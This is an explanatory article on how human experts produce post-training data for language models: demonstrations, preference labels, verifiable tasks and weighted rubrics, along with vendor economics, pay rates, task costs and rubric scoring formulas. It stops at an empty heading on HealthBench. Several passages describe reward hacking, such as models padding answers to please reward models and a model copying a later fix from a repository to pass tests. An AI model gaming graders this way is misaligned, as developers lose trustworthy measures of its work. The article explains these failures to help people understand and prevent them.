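# Human-written training data and expert rubrics for language models: what they cost, how fast they can be made and where they run out

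## What people contribute to a model after pretraining

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two phases. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions of the next token in an enormous body of text. Most of this text comes from the web, and hardly anyone who wrote it had a model in mind. Post-training is all the training that follows, which makes the model useful and well behaved. In this phase, people write example answers, problems and criteria for good work specifically for the model, and they compare the model's own answers. Many of these people are now lawyers, doctors and engineers.

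A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. Given a contract and the words "Summarise this", it may well add another clause, since documents often continue that way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. At OpenAI, they used a modest amount of human work to train a model named InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Raters who had produced none of the training data favoured the InstructGPT models about as strongly.

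### One contract, four contributions

Suppose a bakery owner asks a model to summarise a forty-page contract with a flour mill. A lawyer can help by writing a half-page summary that gives the price and the term, warns that the mill may raise the price every January, and ends with the ninety days' notice that either side must give. This is a demonstration, an example answer or worked solution for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations using the same method as pretraining, but with better material. The model predicts the lawyer's summary token by token, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the lawyer's wording more likely. From many such examples the model learns the form of a good summary, including its length, order and tone. It gets little information about which departures from the example would matter, because omitting the January price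 rise and rewording the opening sentence both count as mismatches.

Imitating human examples may also cap a model's performance and keep it from finding better approaches of its own, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A model can instead be trained on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Guo and colleagues used distillation to pass the reasoning of their model, DeepSeek-R1, on to several smaller ones.

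Preference comparisons, checkable tasks and rubrics are mostly used for reinforcement learning, a different kind of training in which the model learns from its own answers. The model makes several attempts at the same request (called rollouts in papers). A grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. People don't have to show the model a good answer, but they do have to build human judgement into the grader.

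For a preference comparison, the lawyer reads two of the model's summaries of the flour contract and marks the better one. The lawyer writes nothing but also gives no reasons, so the developer needs a great many such choices. The developer uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer and can score answers that no person has read. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The summarising model then learns to write what the reward model predicts a lawyer will like. This is an imprecise target, partly because people disagree about which answer is better. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, a rate that Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. Reward models also tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting (Gunjal,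 Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards*). If padding raises the score, the model will learn to pad, which is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, or scoring well on the grader without doing what its makers wanted to measure.

A checkable answer leaves less room for that. The lawyer supplies the contract, asks for the last day the bakery can give notice before the contract renews on 31 December, and records the answer, 2 October. A short program compares the model's date with the lawyer's to produce a verifiable reward, a training score that a program can compute. Over many attempts, the model learns to find the renewal and notice clauses and combine them, using whatever reasoning gets the date right. The prompt and its grader together make up a task. More elaborate tasks also need an environment, the software in which the model works. Barber and Denain, who interviewed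 18 people at start-ups and AI developers for the research institute Epoch AI, give as examples a code repository, an imitation of Airbnb and a copy of Excel.

The notice date is a small part of the summary, and no simple program can grade the rest. So the lawyer writes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for judging answers to this prompt. One criterion might be that the summary gives the notice period. Another, with more weight, might be that it warns of the January price rise. A third might be that it does not promise compensation for late delivery, which the contract excludes. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, then marks each criterion as met or not met in each attempt, and the results make up the score. Papers call this practice LLM-as-judge. From the scores, the model being trained learns which facts a lawyer would insist on including, without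 seeing a lawyer's summary. Rubrics are much older than language models, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces them to educational measurement.

### Why some tasks teach nothing

Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ in quality. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 with a method called GRPO. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO compared each attempt's score with the average of the 16. If five attempts find the right notice date, they score above the average and their reasoning becomes more likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the question contributes nothing to the change in the weights.

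*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such a set of attempts a silent group, and cautions that the question may still be useful because another 16 attempts might have given mixed results. The chance of this depends on the question's difficulty. If a model solves a question 2 per cent of the time, all the attempts will fail in about 72 per cent of groups of 16, but in only 27 per cent of groups of 64. This fits the rule of thumb that Barber and Denain heard from several interviewees, who wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the rate is exactly zero, the task may be impossible.

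Under the common training method, which scores each attempt at a question against the group's average, a question stops being useful once the model always answers it correctly. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, documents how the share of such questions keeps growing during training. The team discarded questions that the model got all right or all wrong and drew new ones until each batch was full. Adding this step to their other changes raised the model's score from 42 to 50 points on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Methods that score each attempt against a fixed standard still get some effect from questions where every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. With the common method, though, the supply of useful tasks shrinks as the model improves, and somebody has to write harder ones.

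### Why mathematics and code came first

Competition mathematics offers hard questions with known answers, and it needs no environment. Guo and colleagues had their model put its final answer in a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, they ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Trained with such rewards and no human examples of reasoning, the precursor of DeepSeek-R1 went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024. The *DAPO* team first had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number, because a program can misread fractions and roots. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly published models, had already introduced the name for this kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

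Programmers can check a piece of code with a small automatic test, called a unit test, but a legal memo has no equivalent. Two competent lawyers can write quite different memos on the same facts, and both can be good. A memo can reach the right conclusion through an argument that no court would accept, or be entirely accurate and still fail the client by omitting the deadline for filing a claim. Medical answers are no easier to check. A good reply to someone who writes in about chest pain depends partly on what that person has not yet said, and it may consist of a question and an instruction to call an ambulance. A program that compares text with a stored answer can detect hardly any of what makes these answers good or bad.

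However, a single profession can include both work that a program can check and work that it can't. Contracts contain dates and sums that a program can check, and code has qualities that no unit test captures. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs.

In one round of DeepSeek-R1's training, gains on checkable tasks did not carry over to open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised an interim version's score on AIME 2024 from 59.0 to 74.0 per cent, but its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that approximates users' preferences on open-ended requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The large gain on Arena-Hard, from 75.6 to 92.3, came only in the final round, which added reward models. That jump may overstate the improvement, since Guo and colleagues had built their reward model for helpfulness from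 comparisons in Arena-Hard's prompt format. They used the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. For tasks such as writing, where they had no reliable reward, they relied on human-annotated examples and kept the reinforcement learning short.

Chen and colleagues call this the verification gap, and rubrics are the main attempt to fill it with a more informative signal than a preference. Gunjal and colleagues describe rubrics as a middle ground between a right-or-wrong check and a ranking, and note that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion. They work at Scale AI, which has an interest in the idea because it sells human-made training data, but the formal point holds regardless.

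### From forty contractors to hired professionals

For InstructGPT, one of the first large efforts, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Their demonstrations, together with prompts from OpenAI's customers, made up a set of about 13,000 training prompts, and their rankings covered 33,000. OpenAI chose the contractors with a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and the ability to spot harmful text. Professional credentials mattered little, and the requests were often ones that anyone could judge. One illustrative prompt is a request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach.

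ChatGPT turned this work into an industry. Data vendors recruit people and sell their tasks, answers, rubrics and gradings to AI developers. They had thousands of workers write what a helpful assistant would say and rate the assistant's replies. *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (Meyer, 2023) described developers as deeply reliant on these hidden workers and not very good at getting the best out of them.

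Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay written after Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, reported that leading developers were already buying fewer demonstrations because the best models answered more reliably than people on all but niche topics. The essay made an exception for new and difficult domains, and the market moved towards them. In the Sequoia Capital talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, says the market shifted from low-skilled crowd workers to lawyers, doctors and bankers in the run-up to 2024. By 2025 Nieman Lab had found dozens of job postings from data vendors that listed journalists as preferred candidates.

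*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, connects this hiring to the verification gap. Training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be of much use, and people in the industry feared a plateau. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy had no objective test, so developers began paying professionals a total of billions of dollars to write criteria that could serve as one.

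Vendors now recruit a very wide range of people. They have advertised for chefs, archivists, private detectives and police sergeants, and one sought an expert in the humour of North American teenagers. Mercor alone pays about 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The work has also become specialised. One person writes a rubric, another grades the rubric, another writes the ideal answer, and others write out the reasoning behind it as a chatbot thinking aloud. Often the vendor wants only requests that current models still get wrong, which the trade calls "stumpers". A retail specialist who was trying to write stumpers using inventory dashboards told the reporter that the task is really hard, though it sounds easy.

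## What expert-written training tasks cost and how long they take

The developer and the data vendor must first agree on what they want, recruit people and try the instructions on a small batch. An expert then writes a request that the model gets wrong, which is about the halfway point of the job. A reviewer reads the task, and a second expert may try to solve it blind. Engineers then measure how often the model succeeds and look for ways it could cheat, and the vendor delivers the tasks that pass these checks. Several of the insiders Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a finished task at $200 to $2,000. Little about this market is public, so outsiders have to piece together the rest from interviews, job advertisements and leaked accounts.

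### Before anyone writes a task

The work starts with a specification. Specifications are intricate documents with many corner cases and priorities, according to Interconnects, whose author bought data for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A specification costs little beyond the drafters' time, but the buyer may then have to wait for experts. Around 2024, buyers had to book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead, because vendors schedule their experts much as AI developers schedule jobs on their chips. Extra writers don't shorten this step, because they can't start writing until it is finished.

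Some tasks also need an environment, such as a copy of a website or app, and more faithful copies cost more. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website such as DoorDash, built to order by overseas developers. OpenAI had bought hundreds of these copies to train its ChatGPT agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. If each copy is used for 200 tasks, the website adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500, which may be more than the task itself costs. The buyer can reuse the copy for later models. More engineers can build more copies at once, but one researcher complained that many sellers just have a model generate a buggy website that is useless for training.

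Training tasks for office work also need files and correspondence. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody describes a legal environment for which lawyers from leading firms wrote up a scenario from a real project and outlined the emails and documents around it. Models then filled in much of the text. Workers describe doing this job in a Chinese-language magazine feature published by 科技迷M, for which the reporter interviewed more than 30 data workers. Teams of consultants, bankers or lawyers at Mercor received email accounts and calendars and produced a hundred or more documents about an invented business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. One worker recalled several 16-hour days in a row. A different team then used the documents to write tasks, so it had to wait for the first team to finish.

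Recruiting is quick by comparison, so more recruiters would save little time. Mercor draws its about 30,000 active contractors from a network of more than five million experts, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Katya, a former journalist who appears in the feature under a pseudonym, got her first offer a few weeks after an AI system interviewed her. For her second project, Mercor emailed her on a Sunday evening and gave her 45 minutes to sign a contract and join the induction call.

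Recruiting sets the hourly wage, the largest part of a task's cost. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks these platforms' public job boards. Between 7 November and 4 December 2026, it found very different rates for the same profession.

| Field | Highest median advertised rate per hour | Lowest median advertised rate per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
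| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Location explains part of the spread in pay, because some platforms hire mainly in poorer countries, but among roles open to US residents, the medians for law, medicine and finance taken together still run from $24 to $300. The best-known figures come from the top of the market. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from October, also lists rates of $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Advertised pay may also not last. Katya's third project was much like her first, but the tasks were harder and the hourly rate was $8 lower.

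A pilot comes next, and it can take weeks. When Hugging Face bought preference comparisons, the vendor delivered them in weekly batches over six weeks. The team used the first weeks to calibrate the instructions and hoped its model would improve by the fourth or fifth. It didn't, because the team's training set-up wasn't ready, and the team had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. Vendors often discount the first batches, so a pilot needn't cost much. Hiring more people for the pilot would mostly mean paying more of them to follow instructions that may still be wrong.

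### Writing, checking and delivery

Writing takes the most paid hours, and adding people shortens it more reliably than any other step, since two lawyers can write two tasks at once. In Foody's example, a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin. Mercor's tasks sell for $50 to $10,000. Some projects already have more writers than work, so adding writers would not speed them up. During Katya's second project, managers would announce on Slack that new tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone in the channel raced to claim them until none were left.

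A reviewer then reads the task, the ideal answer and the rubric, which adds the reviewer's hourly pay to the cost. More reviewers shorten the wait for review if they know the field well enough to catch a specialist's mistakes.

Some tasks also need a blind solve, in which a second expert attempts the task without seeing the answer. This matters most when the model has failed every time, because its failures look the same whether the task is very hard or the writer made it impossible by leaving out a document or getting the answer wrong. If the second expert succeeds, the buyer knows the task is feasible. The check can cost as much as a complete solution, so a vendor has good reason to reserve it for the tasks that need it. Different experts can solve different tasks in parallel.

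Engineers set the difficulty by having the model attempt each task many times and measuring its pass rate. Buyers want tasks of varied difficulty, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested a mix in which the model solves some tasks 30 per cent of the time, some 5 per cent and some never. Most of the cost at this stage is computing, so adding experts makes no difference unless the tasks turn out too easy and go back to the writers.

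The same attempts show whether the model can cheat. In a code repository, for example, it may find a later version of the program and copy the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Foody says Mercor tests a rubric by using it to score ten attempts by the model the customer wants to improve. Automated checks and human reviewers then judge whether the scores match the goal. A good rubric should rank a hundred attempts roughly as experts would.

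METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, does comparable work, which gives an idea of how long this takes. It runs six attempts at each test task, flags suspicious ones automatically and by hand, and has several people review those. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the runs should in theory finish in about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to check the results. More reviewers would speed up the reading, but every repair to a grader requires new attempts, which can't start until the repair is finished.

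Delivering the data costs almost nothing, but the timing depends on the contract. Contracts with experts typically last at least a quarter, according to Kourabi and Patel. Barber and Denain heard of orders worth six or seven figures per quarter, including several of $300,000 to $500,000. Vendors sometimes miss the schedule. Interconnects mentions several cases in which the buyer got its data only after threatening legal or financial action.

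### Why quality control is harder than finding experts

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and controlling quality is hard. Another said the company's revenue was held back only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard.

A vendor can check a lawyer's degree before hiring, but to find out whether the lawyer's rubric is any good, it has to pay another lawyer to read it closely or wait until a model has trained on it. Qualifications are a poor guide because writing a good task takes some skills that a legal career doesn't teach. The interviewees mentioned expert prompting and a sense of how people use AI tools. One thought that a very heavy user of a coding agent might be better than an AI researcher at judging what models can't yet do.

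Vendors' monitoring can make matters worse by leading contractors to under-record their hours. At Mercor, a program called Insightful records working time to the second, and the company may deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Chris, a television writer in the feature, feared losing his place if he worked too slowly, so he switched the program off while he read instructions, and when he went over the limit he finished the task unpaid. Anyone who estimates costs from such records will therefore underestimate how long the work takes, and a manager who uses them to set the next time limit will set it too low.

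The time limit for the retail specialist who wrote stumpers about inventory dashboards fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, had that chatbot make it sound more human. Nearly all the workers in the feature said that demands rose during a project while time limits and pay fell. The customer in such a project pays for several hours of expert judgement per task but may get only a few minutes.

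All the data vendors strictly forbid contractors to use AI, according to the feature, and their employees describe filtering out machine-written text as a constant battle. Foody, however, says that experts building a set of legal documents should definitely use a chatbot, and that an AI assistant can also help them write tasks. The two positions can be reconciled because some materials need more expertise than others. Filler emails in an invented law firm only have to be realistic, but rubric criteria have to catch mistakes that the model doesn't recognise as mistakes, which is why contractors are hired to write them.

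Barber and Denain's interviewees don't say what share of tasks contains undisclosed machine writing, and the vendors may not know. The retail specialist's last step was designed to defeat the kind of check that vendors would use to count such tasks.

### What ten thousand tasks cost

Suppose that experts earn $100 an hour and take four hours to write a task, and that checking it costs another $120. Each draft costs $520. If the vendor accepts 70 per cent of drafts, it pays for about 1.43 drafts for every task it can sell, which comes to $743. If it also keeps a third of the selling price, then

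price = (4 × $100 + $120) ÷ 0.70 ÷ (1 − 1/3) ≈ $1,114.

The price of $1,114 falls in the middle of the range that Barber and Denain heard. Pay has the largest effect on it. Hiring an attorney and a reviewer at $400 an hour each raises the price fourfold, to about $4,460. Adding a four-hour blind solve costs $400 per draft and raises the original price to about $1,970. If the vendor accepts only half the drafts, the original price rises to $1,560.

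Ten thousand tasks at $1,114 each cost about $11.1 million. Experts have to write about 14,300 drafts to produce them, which takes 57,000 hours, or just under six weeks for 500 experts working 20 hours a week. Mercor alone could easily supply those hours, since its experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to Foody.

Set-up takes additional time, which extra staff hardly shorten. If the specification, recruiting, pilot and first round of checks on the graders take five weeks, the whole order takes nearly eleven. Five weeks is optimistic if the pilot goes as it did at Hugging Face. Doubling the experts to 1,000 cuts the total to about eight weeks, and with 5,000 experts it would still be about five and a half. Rapid hiring may also lower the share of usable drafts. At an acceptance rate of 50 per cent, the same order needs 80,000 hours of writing instead of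 57,000, so the vendor loses part of the time it gained by hiring more experts.

The one-third margin matches Mercor's accounts. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 per cent came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Gross revenue is everything that customers pay, including the part that Mercor passes on to its contractors, which is about two-thirds according to a Chinese summary of the report by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. (The summary mistakes the 70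 per cent for year-on-year growth.)

These figures also give a rough upper limit on average pay. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, or $164 an hour if all of it went to the 2.5 million hours worked in the second quarter. The money also had to cover the first quarter, so the true average must have been lower, and the attorney paid $400 an hour is a rare case.

In Foody's largest example, some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and a customer might pay $2,000 for a legal task. An order of that size at that price would come to $1.2 billion a year. Mercor's total revenue was running at a yearly rate of $2 billion in June 2026, so either the usual task costs much less or such orders are very unusual. The research firm Sacra estimates that the yearly rate was $3 billion at the end of October, and investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

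Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46 per cent in 2027 and 56 per cent in 2030. At 46 per cent, the price in the worked example would rise from $1,114 to about $1,376 if pay and working time stayed the same. If the price stayed the same, the money for experts would fall from $743 per task to about $602, which would mean lower pay, fewer hours or fewer rejected drafts. The workers in the feature already describe lower pay and fewer hours.

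### Why developers build their own data teams

A developer that hires experts directly keeps the vendor's margin, which is $3.7 million on the ten thousand tasks in the example. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently taken substantially more of the work in-house. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team and runs Feather, a private platform for contractors. xAI has hired what it calls AI tutors since its launch.

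Confidentiality is another reason, because a list of the tasks that a developer orders shows what its next model is supposed to be good at. When Meta took over most of Scale AI, several competitors largely stopped buying from Scale so that Meta would not learn which data they wanted most. Vendors can also lose data. Mercor lost Meta's business because of a breach in spring 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. In some fields, especially AI research, the best experts already work for the developer.

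Without a vendor, however, a developer has to find the experts, pay them, check their work and keep them busy between projects, and the costs of this may well use up much of the $3.7 million saved on the margin. Foody argues that few companies can match a specialist's economies of scale. As a vendor he has an interest in saying so, but Barber and Denain heard a similar argument from a founder who said of the large vendors that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a developer can hire. Developers also need very different experts from one quarter to the next, so a permanent team of chemists is of little use when the next model has to learn bookkeeping.

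Anthropic, by contrast, buys from more than a dozen environment companies and is often a start-up's first customer, according to Kourabi and Patel, probably so that competition brings prices down. Managing so many suppliers is a burden, and Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic has set up a platform to deal with them and requires them to build on particular technical frameworks in most fields. Google needs fewer such suppliers because it already owns Docs, Sheets and Maps and doesn't have to pay anyone to copy them.

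### How longer tasks raise the bill

A four-hour task is short by current standards. METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, most of which involve software.

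The cost of a demonstration rises in proportion to the length of the task. At $100 an hour, an expert who shows the model how to do a one-hour task costs $100, and a 27-hour task costs $2,700. Ten thousand one-hour demonstrations would keep the 500 half-time experts busy for a week. Ten thousand 27-hour demonstrations would take them 27 weeks and cost $27 million in wages. If reviewers accept 70 per cent of the 27-hour demonstrations, the wages for rejected work come to about $1,160 for each one accepted, so checking long demonstrations halfway through saves money.

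The 27-hour figure is uncertain because it depends on how long people take. The professionals METR timed have about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge, and someone who knew the project would be faster. In an earlier set of tasks, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure between about 12 and 62 hours. The growth rate of the horizons, however, changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the reanalysis.

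Long tasks also take longer to produce, however many experts are available. METR counts a task as long only if people couldn't easily divide it among themselves. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a long task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An expert working 20 hours a week needs more than a week for a 27-hour task. Foody expects developers to want tasks of 100 or even 1,000 hours. At the same wage and weekly hours, a 1,000-hour demonstration would cost $100,000 and take one expert almost a year.

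Reinforcement learning avoids part of this expense because nobody has to write a full solution for the model to imitate. An experienced lawyer can base a task and its grader on a case that took months and that a client has already paid for, as the lawyers did for Mercor's legal environment. It is harder to save money on the checks. A blind solve of a 27-hour task takes about 27 hours, and a reviewer checking whether the scores are fair has to read the model's output from several long attempts. The cost of a task therefore probably grows more slowly than its length, but the sources don't include figures for the difference.

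### Why tasks expire

Developers may drop a task well before the model passes it every time. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested doing so at a pass rate of around 70 per cent. The model could still learn from the task at that point, because all 16 attempts in a group would succeed only about 0.3 per cent of the time. That share rises to 44 per cent at a pass rate of 95 per cent, and to 85 per cent at a pass rate of 99 per cent. Dropping tasks at 70 per cent lets developers use the attempts on harder ones, where the model has more to learn.

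This is one reason to buy some tasks that the model can't yet solve at all. They are of no use at first, but they become useful as the model improves, and they last longest. They also most need a blind solve, which adds to their price. Environments last longer than the tasks in them because a developer can write new, harder tasks for the same copy of Slack. Successful attempts at old tasks can also serve as demonstrations in other stages of training.

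METR's tests, which it uses for measurement and not training, show how quickly even long tasks can run out. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May, it was warning that the set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

Production time makes this harder for developers, because if a vendor matches the difficulty to the model that exists when the order is placed, some tasks will be too easy by the time they arrive. Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.6 in the nearly eleven weeks it takes to produce the ten thousand tasks. The vendor can aim for harder tasks from the start, but then more drafts will need a second expert to confirm that they can be solved.

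## What a grading rubric is and what experts put into it

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers that no program can check. Each criterion is a statement about the answer, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance now", that a judge model marks as true or false. Each criterion also has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for an error. The size of the weight reflects how much the criterion matters.

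Chen and colleagues distinguish these yes-or-no rubrics from two looser forms that teachers also use, holistic rubrics, which produce a single overall mark, and analytic rubrics, which rate qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately. Yes-or-no statements may be easier for a judge model to assess. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a judge model on 100 chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no criterion, whether an answer was factually accurate. On four criteria with graded scales, it matched only 38 to 58 per cent of the time, though it was usually within one step. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, which is too few to show that such criteria are easier in general.

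An expert can write a rubric for one prompt or for a class of prompts. In *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, six tasks that follow the same professional procedure share one 100-point rubric. One expert drafts it and another applies it to all six tasks to find gaps. In *FinProBench* (2026), an average of about 65 per cent of a task's criteria are shared across a professional role, and the rest are new. Sharing saves work, but shared criteria have to be more general. Farrow, Li and colleagues planted errors in medical answers in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) and found that rubrics with question-specific criteria caught more of them than general criteria did, though neither did well.

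### Rubrics and other ways of judging an answer

Suppose a man writes that his 61-year-old father has had a tight chest and an aching left arm for half an hour, and asks whether they can wait until morning. A doctor could write an ideal reply and have a judge model compare other replies with it. Like a demonstration, this reference answer doesn't show which of its parts matter, and the judge model may rate an equally good reply as wrong because it differs.

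A unit test gives the same verdict every time because a program runs it. With a rubric, a judge model reads the reply, so the verdict can depend on the model, but the model can recognise the advice not to wait however it is worded. A preference comparison picks the better of two replies without showing whether either is good, so it would still pick one if both told the man to wait until morning.

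A general principle such as "be careful with medical advice" applies to every prompt, but the judge has to work out that being careful in an emergency means sending for an ambulance. The rubric's writer works this out beforehand, which can bring the judge's scores much closer to those of experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between a judge model's scores and those of human experts rose from 0.204 to 0.627 when the judge received the rubric. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt used without the rubric, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

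### What makes a criterion usable

A criterion should check one thing. If it requires a reply to say both to call an ambulance and not to drive, the judge has no correct verdict for a reply that mentions only the ambulance. For *PRBench*, a set of legal and financial rubrics from Scale AI, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) forbade their experts to combine requirements in this way, but the rule is hard to keep. One of their published examples, about a bank's cash reserves, has a 10-point criterion that requires an answer to state all four steps on a list, so an answer that states only three should get no points.

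The judge should also be able to apply the criterion without outside knowledge. To apply "recommends a correct dose of aspirin", a judge model has to know the correct dose, so the criterion should state it, as in "recommends 300 mg of aspirin". Farrow and colleagues scored 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct and one false answer. The results depended heavily on the judge model with a general rubric, but much less with very specific rubrics. Without the criteria that checked particular facts, the most specific rubrics gave tied scores to 39 per cent of the hardest pairs, up from 3.6 per cent.

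A criterion also has to affect the result. If every answer meets it, as current models' answers would meet "is written in clear English", it costs money to grade but doesn't help tell good answers from bad ones. If it repeats another criterion, the same point counts twice. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which examines medical benchmarks, uses a list of rubric faults that includes both problems, along with vague wording, needless strictness and missing requirements. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes how a panel of experts compiled the list. The experts criticised real rubrics in their own words and grouped the complaints. They stopped after 85 rubrics, when further ones no longer produced new kinds of fault.

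Experts also need rules for assigning weights. Those who worked for Akyürek and colleagues first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number between −10 and +10. They reserved 8 to 10 for points without which the answer would fail.

### From verdicts to a score

A doctor might write this short rubric for the question about the father:

- +5: tells the son to call an ambulance now
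- +3: says that the father should not drive himself to hospital
- +2: tells the father to sit down and rest while they wait
- −5: suggests that the father take someone else's heart medicine

The usual formula, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ignores the minus signs and counts an avoided error as an achievement:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

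The weights here add up to 15. A reply that recommends the ambulance and the rest, but doesn't mention driving, scores 12/15 if it avoids the medicine error and 7/15 if it commits it. A blank reply scores 5/15, because it earns the 5 points for not recommending anyone's heart medicine.

This design flaw gets worse as the rubric's author lists more errors. With two more criteria at −5, the blank reply would score 15/25. OpenAI's formula for its medical benchmark HealthBench, which Akyürek and colleagues also use, avoids the problem. It subtracts points for the errors a reply makes and divides by the positive weights alone, which total 10 here. Rao and Callison-Burch do the same but raise any negative score to zero.

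| Reply | Mahmoud and colleagues | HealthBench | Rao and Callison-Burch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance and rest, no error | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ambulance and rest, with the error | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Blank | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the error | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

For any single prompt, the flawed formula and HealthBench's formula rank replies in the same order. The points a blank reply gets therefore do little harm when a training method only compares attempts at the same prompt. They matter when someone averages scores over many prompts, because a blank reply scores higher on prompts with more listed errors. Raising negative scores to zero does change the order, because a reply containing only dangerous advice then ties with a blank one. OpenAI lets individual replies score below zero and raises only a model's average to zero when it is negative.

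A blank reply can still earn points, depending on how a criterion is worded. Gunjal and colleagues phrase errors positively, for example as "the response avoids misinformation". If the doctor rewrote the −5 criterion as +5 for not suggesting someone else's medicine, a blank reply would score 5/15 under HealthBench's formula too. To prevent this, Akyürek and colleagues word every criterion as something present in the answer, whether good or bad.

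### How OpenAI built HealthBench

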